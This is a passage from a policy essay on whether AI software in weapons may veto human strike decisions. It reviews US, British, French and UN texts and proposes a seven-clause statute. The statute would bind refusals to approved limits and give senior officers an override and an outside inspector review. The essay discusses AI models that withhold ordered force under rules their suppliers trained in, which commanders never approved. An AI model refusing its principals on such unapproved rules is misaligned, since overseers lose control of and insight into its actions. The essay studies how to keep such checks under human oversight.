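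These provisions let people stop machines, but they barely address whether a machine may block a human decision. Read literally, the ban on using AI for a "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" does not cover a decision to withhold one. "Ultimate human responsibility" suggests that a commander should be able to overrule software, but it is also compatible with a lock, since a commander can be responsible for choosing a missile that has one. The right to manual control may not be a general override either. Closely related wording in S. 4682, a bill in the U.S. Congress, requires manual control for when autonomous systems are degraded, jammed or spoofed, which does not cover a model that is working normally when it blocks a shot. The bill also requires its safeguards only "to the maximum extent practicable".

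The Senate draft would create a central repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If the Pentagon recorded false blocks there as well as wrongful strikes, Congress would have some figures that nobody now publishes, which would help to settle the argument about harm. The office that would have to test the weapons is in a poor position to help, because the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds.

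The committee approved the bill 18 to 9. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that Kelly voted against it even though it included his AI provision, and that the provision, if enacted, would in effect override Trump's June memorandum. The House version mandates updates to policy on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. The two chambers have to agree on one text.

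In early December 2026 the defence bill was still not law, but the Pentagon was pressing ahead with a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which needs authorization from Congress. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a memo of 30 November under which the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not legislate. The command is due to begin operating by October 2027, so it may be using large numbers of drones before any statute specifies who may limit them.

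| Text | Status in early December 2026 | What it means for a veto | Who could override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear provision, fiscal 2025 defence act | Law | Neither requires one nor expressly forbids one | Not stated |
| Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon policy; 2023 is the latest public text | Requires one when a weapon cannot stay within its limits | The operator, if the link works |
| Trump's June memorandum | Presidential policy | Forbids a supplier's secret power to block; unclear about one that officials approve | Not stated |
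| Senate draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill | Approved in committee, not law | Requires ways for people to stop a weapon; does not address suppliers' refusals | Commanders and operators, by implication |
| S. 4682 | A separate bill with similar wording | The same | Operators, when the autonomous system is degraded, jammed or spoofed |
| Gillibrand's bill | Introduced in June as a separate bill | Restricts AI in nuclear targeting; creates no veto | Does not arise |

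### Britain, France and the UN talks

In 2022, Britain's Ministry of Defence ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", which can mean supervising the weapon as it operates or setting its limits beforehand. A check that enforces a commander's limits is therefore a form of human control under British policy, much as it is under the American directive. A refusal that a supplier trained into the weapon would not be, and the policy has no procedure for approving one. Britain has joined the First Additional Protocol, so Article 36 binds it, but ministers set the policy and could change it without a vote in Parliament.

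A French opinion bears more directly on suppliers. In 2021 an ethics committee that advises France's defence ministry rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons but was willing to accept partly autonomous ones under conditions. The main difference between the two is whether the machine can act on rules that commanders have not set and approved. The committee was worried about a weapon that widened its own permission to attack, but the same principle would exclude one that followed its supplier's private rules about when to hold back. It would allow any limit that commanders had approved. Like the British policy, the committee's opinion is not a statute.

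In all three countries, then, the executive mostly decides. Congress could at least give an American veto a statutory basis through the defence bill it passes every year.

International law might one day require certain checks. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN-backed treaty on arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. In 2019 they agreed on eleven guiding principles. One calls for states to operate such weapons within "a responsible chain of human command and control", which leaves little room for a supplier to decide on strikes. They have agreed on little else. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that the talks still have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon.

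In 2023 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons told their expert group to draw up the elements of a possible agreement. Drafts included limits on targets, duration and area, and mechanisms for weapons to deactivate themselves. In November 2025, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 156 to 5 for a nonbinding resolution urging the group to finish. The United States and Russia voted against it. The group's mandate ran until the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a binding text.

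A treaty like those drafts would require the kind of veto that Directive 3000.09 already orders, but would probably leave each state to decide who builds the veto and who may override it. The treaty would still be useful to a democracy, because legislators would have to approve it or pass a law to carry it out, and could settle both questions then.

### A model provision

None of these texts meets all the conditions for a delegated veto: a founding law, a narrow remit, rules that users know in advance, outside review and an override. For the United States, a statute that did might contain seven clauses:

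1. A weapon, or software that a weapon needs in order to fire, may withhold force that an authorized commander has ordered only under a limit on a list approved by the Secretary of Defense.
2. The list must include places on the current no-strike list and protected emblems that planners did not expect. The Secretary may add a limit only if it protects people or places that the law of war already protects, or keeps a weapon within its commander's orders.
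3. Suppliers may propose limits but not add them. They must disclose every refusal they have built in or discovered.
4. For each limit, the Secretary must set the highest acceptable rate of false blocks and test the weapon against it. The commanders who will use the weapon and the defence committees of Congress receive the full list and the results.
5. An officer senior to the one who ordered the strike may override a block, and must record the reason. In self-defence, the senior person present may do so. If there is no time to ask, the weapon follows a setting that an officer chose before launch.
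6. An inspector outside the command that uses the weapon examines blocks and overrides, and reports to the defence committees twice a year.
7. The Secretary may suspend a limit for 30 days by written order, with a copy to the committees within two days. Only Congress may extend the suspension.

The first clause supplies the founding law and closes the authorization gap for weapons. It leaves out planning aids because staff can do that work another way if a model declines. The second clause keeps the remit narrow. It would let a missile turn away from an ambulance at the workshop, but would not let software stop the strike because it predicted the attack would anger the town. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons would not qualify for the list either, because it concerns a whole class of weapon. The company could still decline to sell its model for that use.

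A supplier cannot fully comply with the third clause, because it cannot list everything its model might refuse. The statute could treat a refusal that nobody knew about as a defect the supplier must help correct, and reserve penalties for refusals the supplier concealed. This would also remove the incentive that the D.C. Circuit's ruling gives suppliers to publish less about their training, provided Congress barred the government from treating disclosed and approved limits as a supply chain risk.

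The fourth clause makes an official responsible for the trade-off between errors. Suppose the Secretary decides that, in a planned attack, a wrongful strike is ten times as bad as blocking a lawful one. A check that stops 70 percent of wrongful strikes and blocks 3 percent of lawful ones is then worth having only if at least one request in about 234 is wrongful. If the inspector's reports suggest that only one in 1,000 is, the Secretary has to demand a more accurate check or defend a different weighting to Congress.

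Suppose next that the missile's seeker detects a red crescent on the workshop roof ten minutes before the planned launch. A senior officer can examine the image, find that it is a known decoy and order the strike, recording the reason. The inspector should look first at overrides justified as self-defence, because that justification is the easiest to misuse.

The seventh clause would cause the most trouble in court, since a President would argue that it intrudes on the power to command. Congress could answer that a rule against hitting hospitals by mistake leaves the President free to choose the campaign and its targets. If a court struck down the 30-day limit, the Secretary could suspend a check indefinitely, but the committees would still receive the order within two days.
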